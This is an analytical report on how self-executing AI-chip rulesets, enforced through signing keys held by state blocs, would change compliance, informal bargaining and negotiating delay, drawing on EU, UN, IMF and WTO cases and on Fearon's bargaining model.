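Levy describes three habits. People write terms they know a court would not enforce, to tell the other side what they expect. They leave terms vague so they can adjust as circumstances change. And they decline to enforce terms that a court would uphold. A firm that sues a supplier over one late delivery may win compensation and lose the supplier. If it lets the matter go, it keeps the relationship and can still threaten to sue over something worse. Levy cites interviews from the early 1960s in which American businessmen said they often planned such matters loosely, even with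 a lot of money at risk, and relied on reputation and continuing trade.

A contract that executes automatically takes away a party's choice to be lenient. Levy thinks this could help some weaker parties and hurt others. People who cannot afford a lawyer might get what a contract promises them, but others are protected by the trouble and expense of enforcing a contract against them. She gives the example of lenders who fit cars with a device that disables the engine as soon as a borrower misses a payment. Before such devices, a borrower who was a week late could usually still drive to work.

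States have similar reasons for leniency. D might have voted for the lower limit and still overlook E's slow progress, because it wants E's help on trade or expects to be late itself one day. Under a treaty, D can be lenient by doing nothing. With signing keys, the chips enforce the new limit unless enough blocs sign to relax it, so leniency requires a formal act by several governments and leaves a record. However, Levy's evidence comes from firms and families that can turn to courts. States usually have no such court, and when they leave a violation unpunished, it can be hard to tell whether they are being patient or are too weak to respond.

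### A ceiling on what a vote can cost

The option to refuse a decision limits how much the decision can harm a state. This report uses a simple model of its own to show why. Carrying out the decision would cause the state a loss *L*, while refusing would cause a loss *k*, which includes fines, retaliation and damage to its reputation. The state complies when *L* is smaller than *k* and refuses when *L* is larger, so its loss is the smaller of the two.

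Under self-execution the state cannot refuse. To escape a decision it finds unbearable, it has to obtain computing power outside the arrangement, at a loss of *e*, the cost of exit. Its loss is therefore the smaller of *L* and *e*. The model assumes that *e* is larger than *k*, because a country normally loses more by replacing its AI chips than by ignoring a treaty. The table uses *k* = 5 and *e* = 15, with values of 2, 6 and 20 for *L* equally likely.

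| Cost of the decision to the state (*L*) | Loss if it can refuse (*k* = 5) | Loss under self-execution (*e* = 15) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 5 | 6 |
| 20 | 5 | 15 |
| Average | 4 | 7.67 |

The average loss nearly doubles, but the small decision costs the same as before and the middle one only slightly more. Of the total increase of 11 across the three decisions, 10 comes from the largest. In general, the rise in the average loss is

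∫ P(*L* > *x*) d*x*, taken from *x* = *k* to *x* = *e*,

where P(*L* > *x*) is the probability that a decision costs the state more than *x*. In the example, two of the three decisions cost more than any value between 5 and 6, which contributes 0.67, and one of the three costs more than any value between 6 and 15, which contributes 3. A state that expects every decision to cost it less than *k* therefore loses nothing when it gives up the power to refuse.

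The state also responds differently to the largest decision. When it can refuse, it does so at a loss of 5 and remains a member. Under self-execution, it leaves at a loss of 15, and the other parties no longer have its participation at all.

The model treats each decision separately, although a state that leaves also escapes every later decision. It allows only full compliance or full refusal, but a state may lose less by making a token effort than by doing either. If the state loses 1 on a token effort that persuades the others to reduce their penalty from 5 to 2, it loses only 3 in total. The model also omits what the state gains when the same rule binds everyone else, which matters for whether the state should join.

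### Refugee quotas in the European Union

The downsides of refusing to comply are hard to measure in real institutions, but some refusals are well documented. The three below concern people, flights and trade, not AI chips, so asking what automatic execution would have changed is a thought experiment. They are also unusually visible, whereas quiet noncompliance is rarely recorded.

In September 2015, hundreds of thousands of people were arriving in Europe to seek asylum, many through Greece and Italy. On 22 September, the EU's interior ministers voted to relocate 120,000 of them to other member states, on top of 40,000 agreed shortly before. The Czech Republic, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia voted against and Finland abstained, but under EU law the majority's decision bound all five.

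The four outvoted states then complied to very different degrees. Hungary took in nobody, Slovakia 16 people, the Czech Republic 12, and Romania several hundred. Poland consented and then changed its mind. Its government had voted in favour but lost an election the following month, and the next government took in nobody.

Hungary and Slovakia asked the EU's Court of Justice to annul the decision, and the Court rejected their case on 6 September 2017. The scheme expired later that month. According to the European Commission, it relocated about 34,700 people, far fewer than the 160,000 planned. Some governments refused to take part, but the total was also low because the scheme covered only nationalities whose asylum claims usually succeeded, and because many willing governments were slow. The Commission sued Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic but not Slovakia, which had taken 16 refugees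 and may have avoided a suit by doing so. On 2 April 2020, more than two years after the scheme ended, the Court ruled that the three had broken EU law, but it imposed no fine.

If relocation could have happened without any government's help, Greece and Italy would have had relief sooner, and Poland's election would have made no difference. Hungary would have received 1,294 people, a small practical burden for a country of nearly ten million. The political damage would have been much greater, because the government had campaigned on rejecting quotas. It would have had to accept an open defeat or leave the EU, and it would probably have accepted defeat, since leaving would have been far more harmful than anything in the vote. Refusing to carry out the decision let it avoid both. Refusal also influenced the EU's 2024 asylum reform, which lets governments pay or provide other help instead of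 taking people in.

### African states and the sanctions on Libya

In December 1988 a bomb destroyed an American airliner over the Scottish town of Lockerbie and killed 270 people. The United States and Britain accused two Libyans and demanded that Libya hand them over for trial in either country. When Libya refused, the UN Security Council banned arms sales to Libya and flights to and from it in 1992, and added financial sanctions in 1993. These measures bound every UN member. The three African states on the Council abstained in the 1992 vote, and the other African states had no vote.

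In June 1998 the Organisation of African Unity, which had 53 members, decided to stop applying the Security Council's sanctions on Libya from September unless the United States and Britain agreed to a trial of the two suspects in a neutral country. It immediately stopped applying them to flights for religious and humanitarian purposes and for the organisation's own business. On 24 August, a week before the deadline, the two governments proposed a trial in the Netherlands before Scottish judges and under Scottish law. The Security Council endorsed the plan three days later. Libya handed over both suspects on 5 April 1999, and the Council suspended the sanctions. In January 2001 the court convicted one of the men and acquitted the other.

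The African states had announced their terms and a date, and none of them had to leave the UN. Their refusal was one of several pressures for a trial. Libya and several regional organisations had long proposed a neutral venue, and in February 1998 the International Court of Justice had ruled, over American and British objections, that it could hear Libya's case. Libya presumably also gave up the suspects partly because of the sanctions, which could have that effect only because most states had applied them for years.

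If the sanctions had executed themselves, no aircraft could have flown to Libya, whatever the African states decided. Those states could still have protested, but the United States and Britain would not have faced the prospect of sanctions collapsing across a continent within weeks, so they would have had less reason to compromise in August. Libya might then have surrendered the suspects on the original terms, but it had not done so in six years, and a longer stalemate seems at least as likely.

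### The return of UN sanctions on Iran

The sanctions on Iran came closer to self-execution, because their return required no new vote in favour. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and the Security Council lifted its sanctions. Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, also contained the "snapback", a procedure for restoring them. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over 'Snapback' Sanctions*, an official account of a March 2026 meeting, a participant in the deal notifies the Council of "significant non-performance", and the old sanctions return 30 days later unless the Council has voted to continue the relief. A permanent member can therefore bring the sanctions back by vetoing the resolution that would continue the relief, and permanent members friendly to Iran cannot use their own vetoes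 to prevent this.

France, Germany and Britain gave notice in August 2025. The Council failed to pass a resolution that would have continued the relief, and according to the United Nations the sanctions returned automatically on 27 September. Russia and China had supported the 2015 resolution that contained the snapback, but they have never accepted this use of it. Russia argues that the United States left the deal in 2018 and that the European states had themselves violated it, so none of them had the right to give notice. Mehr News' *Russia, China veto US resolution about Iran sanctions*, a report from an Iranian agency, adds that both countries believe resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and that its expiry ended the Council's business with Iran's nuclear programme.

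A year later the sanctions were formally in place, but the Council could not agree on how to monitor them. In September 2026, the day after the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency referred Iran to the Council, Russia and China opposed other members' attempt to revive the committee that supervises the sanctions (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*). On 17 September the two countries vetoed an American draft that would have extended the mandate of the panel of experts for a year. Eleven members voted in favour, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. According to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026), the committee had no chair and could not work, and Russia and China had already rejected eight candidates for the panel. Britain's ambassador said the veto left the sanctions "fully in force" and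 binding on every UN member.

The snapback automated the legal decision but left its execution to governments. Customs officers still have to stop arms shipments, and banks still have to freeze accounts. If the sanctions had executed themselves in Russia and China too, they would have been in force there while the two governments disputed the notice. The dispute would also have changed, because a machine can check that a listed participant gave notice and that 30 days have passed, but it cannot judge whether that participant had forfeited its right by breaking the deal unless someone has specified whose judgement it should accept. Russia and China might well have refused to accept the snapback in 2015 if they had known they could never dispute its use in practice.

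The case does not fit neatly on either side of the scholarly debate. Russia and China raise the kind of dispute over meaning that Chayes and Chayes describe, but their interpretation also suits their interests. After the veto, the United States accused them of protecting prohibited defence cooperation with Iran, and Britain accused Russia of receiving Iranian-designed drones for its war in Ukraine.

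### Who can afford to refuse

Strong states can break their commitments at less risk than weak ones. Russia and China can obstruct a sanctions committee for a year because they have vetoes and because few governments would risk punishing them. A small state that openly traded arms with Iran could expect much harsher treatment. Older cases reported by Chayes and Chayes show the same pattern. In the 1970s the United States pressured South Korea and Taiwan into abandoning plants that could have produced material for nuclear weapons. But the Soviet Union kept an illegal radar for years, and the United States covered its missile silos with shelters after promising not to hide them from Soviet observation. The cases differed in the stakes as well as in the strength of the offenders, since one radar matters less than a new nuclear power.

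Under the GATT system, both parties to a trade dispute had to accept a panel's findings before they took effect, and Downs and colleagues report that large states could easily frustrate the panels. The United States could also enforce its own complaints. Between 1974 and 1994 it imposed or publicly threatened retaliation in half the cases it brought, which a small exporter could hardly have done. The WTO later reversed the rule, so that a panel's findings take effect unless every member rejects them. This automatic step helped weak states, because they no longer needed the consent of the states they accused.

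Tolerating violations can also weaken a rule. Downs and colleagues describe eleven fisheries commissions whose catch limits rich countries often broke, although they could have afforded to monitor their fleets. Each government saw little point in restraining its own fishermen while others ignored the limits. Before Krasnoyarsk, the Soviet Union had built other radars up to 400 kilometres from the border, and some observers thought that American silence about those encouraged it to build further inland. If the other blocs overlook E's first run above 10^24 FLOP, D's developers will ask why they should still respect the limit.

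The loss model can represent unequal power by assigning states different losses for refusing a decision or exiting. Suppose a strong bloc, whose trade the others need, loses 1 by refusing a decision, while a weak state loses 12. With the same three decisions of 2, 6 and 20, the strong bloc loses 1 on average and the weak state 6.67. Now suppose the decisions execute themselves, and the strong bloc would lose only 8 by exiting, because it makes some of its own chips, while the weak state would lose 30. The average losses rise to 5.33 and 9.33, so the weak state still loses more, but the gap narrows from 5.67 to 4. With these numbers, the strong bloc also gives up more by accepting self-execution, since its average loss rises by 4.33 and the weak state's by 2.67. An arrangement for AI chips could hardly work without the strong bloc, which has the most chips to govern.

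## Informal bargaining before and after a vote

A strong bloc seldom has to break a rule it dislikes, because it can often get the rule relaxed first. Its finance minister might call the head of an international organisation, or its diplomats might settle a text privately with three other delegations, and the formal meeting then approves the result. In *Informal governance in international organizations*, Stone (2013) defines informal governance as unwritten rules and shared expectations that substantially modify a treaty's provisions or replace them. He notes that many international organisations never vote, or almost always vote unanimously, so their voting rules explain little about which governments get their way.

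Self-execution would allow informal bargaining before a vote but remove most of it afterwards. Whether this would help strong or weak states depends on what they use the bargaining for, and findings from studies of lending, trade and European law differ.

### Influence beyond the votes

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to countries in financial crisis and attaches conditions to its loans, such as cuts in public spending. Stone's main observation in *Controlling Institutions* (2011), according to PONARS Eurasia's account of a discussion of the book, is that the United States has 17% of the votes but "runs the show". Stone argues that the American government can deal directly with the Fund's management because the Executive Board, which represents the member states, is weak and the management has wide discretion.

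Other members tolerate this because they need the United States to take part. A state with good alternatives outside an organisation cannot credibly promise to follow a rule that would hurt it badly, since everyone knows it could leave. The others let it take control when its interests are strongly affected, and in return they get more formal power in ordinary times than their strength would justify. According to Stone, this unwritten bargain lasts only if intervening does the strong state some harm, usually through bad publicity. Without that harm, the strong state would intervene all the time and membership would lose its value for the rest, but if the harm were too great, the strong state might turn away from the organisation.

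Private pressure leaves few records, so Stone looks for its effects. If he is right, the Fund makes exceptions mainly when countries that matter to the United States urgently need money. He tests this with the Fund's records of which conditions borrowers met, which ones the Fund changed or waived, and when it suspended a loan. He also follows five crises, from Mexico in 1994 to Argentina in 2001. He concludes in *Controlling Institutions* that informal practices exist primarily to serve powerful states, while formal rules generally protect the weak. Some leniency may instead come from the Fund's staff, who have their own reasons to fear that the collapse of an important economy would spread.

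Members of the GATT, and later of the WTO, have taken their decisions by consensus, so even the smallest country can formally veto a proposal. Steinberg (2002), in *In the Shadow of Law or Power?*, examines how this works when the members are so unequal. In law-based bargaining, states rely on the procedure, and everyone gains by roughly similar amounts. In power-based bargaining, they use threats from outside the rules, so the results are lopsided and may leave some members worse off. He finds that states opened rounds of trade talks with law-based bargaining but used power-based bargaining at the close, when they fixed the binding rules. The powerful states kept the consensus rule because the debates it required gave them information they could use in setting the agenda.

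The Uruguay Round, which created the WTO in 1995, ended with such a threat. The WTO came with a new version of the GATT, and the United States and other countries announced that they would withdraw from the old one. A developing country could still veto the new, broader obligations, but it no longer had a reason to, because it could not fall back on the old agreement with these countries. More generally, WilmerHale's *Decision Making in the World Trade Organization* (2005) notes that members differ in their ability to maintain a veto.

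### Sparing a government in trouble

Informal practice can also protect a government that others could overrule under the formal rules. Kleine (2013), in *Informal Governance in the European Union*, describes a 2007 proposal to define wine as a product of grapes. It would have forced makers of a traditional apple wine in the German state of Hesse to rename their product, and a regional election campaign was under way there. The other governments could have outvoted Germany, but they sent the proposal to an informal committee, which accommodated Germany's objection and asked for nothing in return.

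Kleine argues that such favours keep the EU working. Governments cannot predict which group a new law will suddenly hurt, or how hard that group will press its government to defy the law. Open defiance would make every member doubt the others' commitment, so they make concessions to prevent it. Because a government might exaggerate its troubles, they let one member judge the case, normally the government holding the Council's six-month presidency, provided that it has nothing to gain from the concession.

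To find such practices, Kleine modelled how governments would behave if they followed the treaties to the letter and compared this with what they did in four periods since 1958. She presents the results in more than fifty small case studies. These cover economic law but not foreign and security policy, which would be closer to an agreement on AI chips, or asylum, where ministers did overrule four governments on refugee quotas in 2015.

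Golub and Ovádek (2024), in *Informal procedures, institutional change, and EU decision-making*, doubt that informal practice ever mattered so much. They study the aftermath of the Luxembourg Compromise, which ended a French boycott of ministers' meetings in 1966. Under its text, ministers would try to find a solution everyone could accept when a decision touched a member's "very important interests". France added that talks had to continue until everyone agreed, and the six governments recorded their disagreement about what should happen if the talks failed. Most scholars hold that the compromise gave every member an informal veto until the 1980s. In 1974 the heads of government renounced the habit of always waiting for unanimity, and Golub and Ovádek find that this had no significant effect on later decisions.

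That result could mean that the governments ignored their own declaration or that they had no such habit to give up. Golub and Ovádek favour the second explanation, mainly because two earlier studies of EU directives found that the formal voting rules had worked as expected. They also point out that Kleine's sources contradict one another: majority voting was "standard practice" by 1977 according to one, but there were about ten votes in 1980 according to another. They argue that counting votes misses the main effect of majority voting, because a government that expects to lose may give way without a vote. A rule that ministers rarely use can therefore still decide the outcome. This criticism weakens Kleine's claim about how common informal vetoes were, but not her account of the apple wine.

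### Where the bargaining would go

Kleine expects governments to be more flexible when they make a law if they cannot easily disobey it later. She notes that EU members write about 99% of EU laws into their national law, and takes this as a sign that the laws were easy to comply with. This is the closest available evidence for what would happen with chips, though writing a law into national law is only part of carrying it out.

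In the five-bloc example, E's diplomats could still negotiate under a treaty after losing the vote. They could discuss the date of E's law, the schedule of inspections, and a grace period for existing projects. With signing keys, these talks would have no purpose because no official in E applies the limit. E would have to get what it wants before four blocs sign, and it would concede more to get it. In the loss model used earlier, E loses 5 from the worst decision if it can refuse and 15 if it can only leave, so it would give up to 5 for an exemption under a treaty and up to 15 under self-execution.

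An exemption would also be harder to keep private, because programmers would have to write it into the ruleset, where every signatory can read it and ask for the same. But some concessions would last longer. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips might permanently allow any workload that certain authorities had once approved. E would value such an approval highly, because no later vote could revoke it.

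Timing is easier to trade. If E has a large run that will finish in May, the other blocs can let the new limit start in June and lose little. They might also leave the drafting to a technical secretariat, which would reopen a back channel. Stone expects informal influence to be easier, and therefore more common, where an organisation's officials have executive discretion. Engineers who decide how a chip counts operations would have a good deal of discretion, so a strong bloc would soon try to influence them.

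As long as E is opposed, the limit needs signatures from A, B, C and D, so each of the four can also ask for something in return for signing. Suppose D wants A to lower a tariff. D's signature takes effect in the chips and cannot be withdrawn, but A's tariff cut is an ordinary promise that A's parliament may delay for a year. D could sign a ruleset that lasts only three months and make its next signature depend on the tariff. But if three signatures are enough to extend a ruleset, A, B and C can keep the lower limit in force without D. D would then be wise to insist on the tariff cut before it signs anything.

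### The pressure of expiry

Suppose nobody can extend the current ruleset, and B and C threaten to shut down all the governed chips by refusing to sign a successor before the current one expires. In a lockdown, A, D and E would lose 20 in total, but B and C would lose only 4, because they own many older chips that no ruleset governs. If the two sides share the benefit of avoiding a lockdown equally, A, D and E pay B and C 8, which leaves each side 12 better off than in a lockdown. The payment is half the difference between the two losses, so it would be zero if both sides would lose the same amount.

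These numbers are invented, and real negotiators may not split the benefit equally, but the example still shows that the power to block is worth most to whoever needs the chips least. In the extreme case Aarne and Petrie describe, a state that had secretly found a way around the restrictions on its own chips would lose nothing in a lockdown, and it could disable everyone else's chips by refusing to sign any update. They warn that even without such a workaround, the threat of expiry could make the system unstable and let a signatory extract excessive concessions.

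But Aarne and Petrie also give the opposite view. A group that can hold up the system could make even the major powers share the benefits of AI fairly or accept a higher standard of safety. A veto could also be justified in principle, because if AI development might endanger everyone, perhaps it should go ahead only with the consent of all the major parties. Aarne and Petrie think this would be more feasible if the veto covered only the chips used for research and development. Chips that run existing systems, some of them critical, could then revert to a baseline ruleset and keep working.

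The calculation partly supports this argument. A country with little AI industry would lose little in a lockdown, so its threat to refuse would be believable. But it can refuse only if it has a key, and in Aarne and Petrie's basic configuration only a few major powers have one. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could share a key as a bloc. A weak state whose hospitals and banks run on governed chips would be in a much worse position, close to that of the developing countries in 1995. Even with a key, it would have little leverage over a bloc that could withstand the ruleset expiring.

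The power to extend the old ruleset weakens the threat, since under a majority rule B and C would need a third bloc to cause a lockdown. This protection is weaker when there are fewer keyholders. Aarne and Petrie point out that with only three, a majority rule for extensions would still let any two threaten a lockdown and make demands of the third. Extensions also let a bloc that is content with the old limit gain from delay, because the chips keep working under that limit. Blocs that want a new limit then have to offer that bloc concessions.

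### Would powerful states demand a veto?

If Stone is right about the IMF, a powerful state accepts a modest vote there because it can intervene when it has to. Chips that apply each ruleset as written would leave no manager to grant such a state a waiver, so it would probably ask for more formal power as compensation.

Aarne and Petrie forecast that major states would insist on a blocking position, which is consistent with this inference. But their reason is the risk of collusion, for example to force a leading developer to share its technology, and they do not discuss the loss of informal influence. Their forecast therefore supports the inference only weakly, and both are predictions about a system that nobody has built.

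Evidence from existing institutions is mixed. At the IMF, the United States has too few votes to decide everyday business alone, so it relies on informal influence over individual loans. But it has enough votes to veto changes to the Fund's charter, which require 85% of the vote. Adopting a new ruleset for chips is more like changing the charter than approving a loan.

The WTO is only a weak counterexample to the inference. The United States and the European Community accepted its automatic dispute findings, giving up their power to block them, without getting a special vote in return. But these findings are compliance-dependent, meaning that a state that loses can keep its policy and accept trade retaliation. Even so, the United States later used another veto to stop appeals altogether. WTO members appoint appeal judges by consensus, and the United States refused to agree to new ones until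 none were left. American officials' stated reason was that the judges had exceeded their mandate.

Blocs of similar strength might want formal rules even if votes were not self-executing. Stone expects informal control to work best when one state dominates. As more countries become able to manipulate the agenda, they can cooperate closely only if they make their procedures more transparent and legalistic. None of five roughly equal blocs could dominate as the United States does at the IMF, so a demand for vetoes would be weak evidence about the effect of the chips.

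Suppose the demand succeeds. A and B get two votes each, C, D and E keep one each, and a ruleset needs six of the seven. A or B can now block any ruleset alone, but the others can outvote any one of C, D or E. At the IMF, weak states receive extra formal power in exchange for tolerating informal influence. Here C, D and E would give up formal power for nothing unless the strong blocs offered them something else. Giving every member a veto would avoid this inequality, but Aarne and Petrie note that the most risk-tolerant member would then set the level of safety for all, and that a larger group would probably include a more risk-tolerant member.

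### Agreement before signature

Governments could also keep bargaining informally but do it before the vote. The keyholders would hold back their signatures until political leaders had agreed, much as the other EU governments held back their votes while Germany had a problem with apple wine. Four blocs could outvote E but would choose not to. If the old ruleset was about to expire, three of them could extend it while the talks continued. The signing would then record an existing agreement, and self-execution would matter only if a bloc later changed its mind.

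Such restraint is plausible, since each bloc may one day be in E's place, but it would have weaker support than in the EU. France could answer a breach of the understanding by boycotting meetings or refusing to apply the law. E could also boycott meetings, but it could not stop the new limit from taking effect on its chips. The blocs would also struggle to find a neutral judge of whether E's troubles were real, because in a race to develop AI all of E's rivals gain when E slows down.

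Negotiations might also move outside the formal arrangement. The Loop's *Why the resurgence of power politics favours informal governance*, an academic commentary, suggests that informal institutions can take over some of the work when formal bodies are deadlocked, as the UN Security Council and the WTO have been. An informal group could also agree on a training limit, but it would take effect on the chips only if enough keyholders signed it.

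This requirement can still leave some members without a say. Golub and Ovádek recall that in the WTO, small meetings of rich countries replaced the slow work of building a majority among all the members, and developing countries lost influence. Suppose A, B and C agree on a ruleset and need one more signature, from either D or E. D and E could block the ruleset if both refused, but each knows that if the other signs first, the new limit will bind it and it will get nothing in return. Each may therefore accept very little in exchange for its signature. Under a treaty, the one that held out could still refuse to carry out the decision.

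## How self-execution changes what is at stake in a vote

Self-execution removes the option to refuse a decision. This increases the most a bloc can lose, so every bloc has more reason to fight over the terms. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) develops a mathematical version of this argument, in which states may bargain harder over an agreement's terms when they have a stronger expectation that it will last. The paper models treaties and does not consider automatic execution, so applying its results to AI chips is an inference.

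### Two states and two possible deals

Earlier theorists had mainly asked whether states would keep their agreements. They often used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which both players gain if both cooperate, but each gains more by cheating while the other cooperates. If the players meet repeatedly, the fear of losing future cooperation can keep both from cheating. They therefore expected more cooperation from states that cared more about the future. Fearon objected that negotiators can nearly always write a treaty in several ways, and that states have to agree on one version before they can keep or break it.

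In his model, two states can share a benefit worth 1 a year. A deal *z* gives state 1 the share *z* and state 2 the share 1 − *z*. Only two deals are available, *x* and *y*. Since *x* is larger than *y*, state 1 wants *x* and state 2 wants *y*. For blocs A and E, the benefit might be a slower and safer race to develop AI, and each deal might exempt a different bloc's preferred type of model from the limit.

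At first, each state waits for the other to concede. While they wait, state 1 loses *c1* a year and state 2 loses *c2*, for example because an arms race continues. When one concedes, both start to carry out the deal that the other wanted. Either state can then cheat and receive *a* per year, which is more than 1, until the other detects the cheating and responds (the detection lag). After that, cooperation ends for good, and the states again lose *c1* and *c2* every year.

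The discount rate *r* measures how quickly a benefit's value to a state falls with delay. A benefit ten years away is worth 37% as much as the same benefit today if *r* = 0.1, and 82% as much if *r* = 0.02.

### Which deals hold

State 1 keeps a deal if its share is at least as good as what it could get by cheating:

*z* ≥ *a*(1 − e^(−*r* × lag)) − *c1* × e^(−*r* × lag)

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not the cost of exit. The right-hand side combines the income *a*, which lasts until the other state responds, with the loss *c1*, which continues forever after that. The same condition applies to state 2, with 1 − *z* and *c2* in place of *z* and *c1*.

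The table uses invented values: *a* = 1.5, costs of 0.2 for each state, and *r* = 0.1.

| Detection lag | Smallest share that keeps a state honest | Deals that hold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Every division |
| 1 year | 0 | Every division |
| 2 years | 0.11 | *z* between 0.11 and 0.89 |
| 3 years | 0.24 | *z* between 0.24 and 0.76 |
| 5 years | 0.47 | *z* between 0.47 and 0.53 |
| 6 years | 0.57 | None |

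Faster detection helps unequal deals most, because the state with the smaller share has the most to gain by cheating. If cheating takes five years to detect, only a nearly equal split lasts. A state that suffers more without an agreement will also accept a smaller share.

In this example, every division holds as long as violations are discovered within about 15 months. If ordinary inspectors can discover a violation within a year, chips that make cheating impossible would not make any more deals hold.

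### How long states hold out

If neither deal would hold, the states have no reason to bargain seriously, since either can sign and then ignore the text. If only one would hold, they have nothing to argue about and can adopt it at once. The difficult case is the one in which both would hold. Each state then weighs the cost of waiting against the chance that the other is about to give in. Fearon shows that if the dispute is not settled immediately, the expected delay is

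(*x* − *y*) / (*r*[1 + *c1* + *c2* − (*x* − *y*)])

With *x* = 0.7, *y* = 0.3, the same costs of 0.2 and *r* = 0.1, each state has a roughly one-in-eight chance of conceding in any year, and the average wait is 4 years. With *r* = 0.02, the average wait is 20 years. More patient states wait longer because winning is worth more to them and conceding today is hardly better than conceding next year.

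These are the longest average delays the model allows. The model also has solutions in which one side may give in at the start. The delay also shrinks when going without an agreement does more damage. In Fearon's example, each state loses 5 a year while it waits, and at a discount rate of 10% they agree within a year about 63% of the time.

The restriction to two deals matters more. If states can propose any division and know each other's costs, standard bargaining models predict immediate agreement, however patient the states are. If they don't know each other's costs, long delays can return, because a state may hold out to show that its costs are low. Fearon also solves a case with unknown costs, in which the winner takes the whole benefit and each state's cost lies between 1 and 2. With *r* = 0.1, a state with a cost of 2 concedes at once, one with a cost of 1.5 after four years, and one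 with a cost of 1.1 after 17. He accepts that bargaining theory does not clearly settle whether patience causes delay when many deals are possible.

### From treaties to chips

A governed chip that blocks a forbidden training run gives a state no time to gain from cheating on that chip. The closest equivalent in the model is a detection lag of zero. But the formula for delay does not include the lag. The deals of 0.7 and 0.3 both hold even with a three-year lag, so enforcing them through chips would not make the states wait any longer.

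The result changes if state 1's preferred deal gives it a share of 0.8. With a three-year lag, state 2 would cheat on that deal because its own share would be only 0.2. State 1 knows this, so the two can settle on 0.3 immediately. With no lag, the 0.8 deal also holds, so state 1 has a reason to wait for it, and the average wait is 5.6 years. Self-execution can therefore make bargaining harder by making one-sided demands worth pursuing.

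Self-execution could also lower the discount rate. Fearon's *r* includes both a state's impatience and the risk that an election, an unstable government or pressure at home might end the deal. A ruleset that stays in force after a change of government removes part of this risk. If that reduced *r* from 0.1 to 0.02, the average wait for the deals of 0.7 and 0.3 would rise from 4 years to 20. Nobody has estimated how large the effect would be, and it would be smaller for a bloc that could easily leave.

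A lockdown as the default outcome has the opposite effect, because it makes the costs of going without an agreement very high. Raising both costs from 0.2 to 5 cuts the average wait at *r* = 0.1 from 4 years to about four and a half months. If the blocs can keep extending the old ruleset, the costs stay low and the longer delays are possible again.

Fearon's model has two states, whereas the example has five blocs. With more than two parties, the others may make a deal without a state that holds out. He thinks this risk makes states less willing to wait, much as a higher discount rate would. During the talks on the Single European Act, France and Germany threatened to form their own free trade area when negotiations with Britain stalled. When four signatures out of five are enough, E runs the same risk if it holds out alone. Under a unanimity rule it doesn't, so unanimity best protects each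 bloc from being outvoted but also most encourages long standoffs.

### Arms control and trade talks

Fearon illustrates his argument with historical cases and does not claim to have tested it thoroughly. US-Soviet arms control is a useful case here because monitoring improved while the rivalry continued. In the 1950s the Soviet Union refused inspections on its territory, and the talks were largely for show. From the early 1960s, satellites could count missiles, which made an agreement possible. The main problem in the negotiations that led to the SALT I agreements of 1972 was then settling the terms: who would give way over missile defences, which missiles to count and how many each side could have.

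Monitoring was only one obstacle. In June 1955, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote in a memo that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not trade away this bargaining power for little in return. He was prepared to pay for an arms race because he expected the Soviet Union to give up first, which is how states behave in the model.

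The test ban of 1963 fits less well. The two governments had negotiated for six years over a ban on all nuclear tests, but could not agree on how many inspections to allow or how to conduct them. They then turned to a limited ban that still permitted underground tests. This ban was easy to enforce because either side could readily detect a test in the atmosphere, and they signed it within weeks. One possible reason easier enforcement led to quick agreement here is that a ban on atmospheric tests left little to bargain over, whereas a missile treaty has to set how many missiles each side can have.

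Deadlines have had mixed effects in trade talks. In the GATT's Kennedy Round, governments made the main concessions in May 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress ran out. In the Uruguay Round, negotiators let such a deadline pass in December 1990, after talks on farm subsidies had collapsed. Congress extended the authority to June 1993, and that date also passed without an agreement. Fearon suggests that the 1990 deadline was less convincing because the law already provided for an extension. For the same reason, a ruleset's expiry would probably put less pressure on the blocs if three of them could extend it.

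Fearon also compares agreements by how long states expect them to last. Russia and Japan have argued for decades over the Kuril Islands, and civil wars often drag on, partly because a border or a constitution may last for generations. Central banks that want to support a currency for a few weeks usually agree quickly. This pattern supports the model, but borders differ from currency operations in many other ways. Fearon uses expected duration only as a rough substitute for the discount rate, which he considers very hard to measure. He also lists other causes of delay, such as technical complexity and the need to build coalitions at home.

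The historical record is also biased, because governments rarely open serious talks on an agreement they think nobody could enforce. The negotiations that historians can study are therefore mostly ones in which enforcement seemed manageable. This makes disputes over terms look more important than they are across all the agreements that states might have wanted.

### What a short ruleset is worth

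The main counterargument is that the stakes depend on how long a decision lasts as well as on how surely it takes effect. A treaty limit that E can evade may still bind it for decades, while a chip limit that E cannot evade may expire in three months. If a deal lasts *T* years, the better version is worth

(*x* − *y*)(1 − e^(−*rT*)) / *r*

more than the worse one. The table gives the result for *x* = 0.7 and *y* = 0.3.

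| How long the deal lasts | Extra value of the better deal, *r* = 0.1 | Extra value of the better deal, *r* = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 year | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| 5 years | 1.57 | 1.90 |
| Permanently | 4 | 20 |

At *r* = 0.1, winning a permanent deal is worth about 40 times as much as winning a three-month one. Patience makes almost no difference for the three-month deal, because all of its benefits come soon. Fearon reaches the same conclusion from his model, in which states settle faster when they have less time to enjoy an agreement.

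The difference is also large in how long holding out is worthwhile. Suppose a state knows that its rival will give in eventually. While it waits, it loses 0.2 a year and forgoes the 0.3 a year it could get by conceding. If cooperation brings benefits only for the next three months, the state should concede now unless its rival will give in within about six weeks. If the deal is permanent and *r* = 0.1, it is worth waiting nearly six years.

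This is a strong reply to the claim that self-execution must raise the stakes of every vote, but it applies less to the rules under which the blocs vote. The list of keyholders, the number of signatures needed and the default outcome would stay the same through many rulesets, so a bloc that accepts bad terms on these points loses something in every later vote. Fearon observes that states may find an international regime harder to set up the stronger they expect it to be. Short-lived rulesets would therefore move much of the hard bargaining to the founding agreement.

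### When the effects outlast the ruleset

A three-month ruleset may also last much longer, because the blocs can renew it. If there is a 90% chance at each expiry that they renew the same terms, the ruleset lasts two and a half years on average, and at *r* = 0.1 the better deal is worth 0.81 instead of 0.10.

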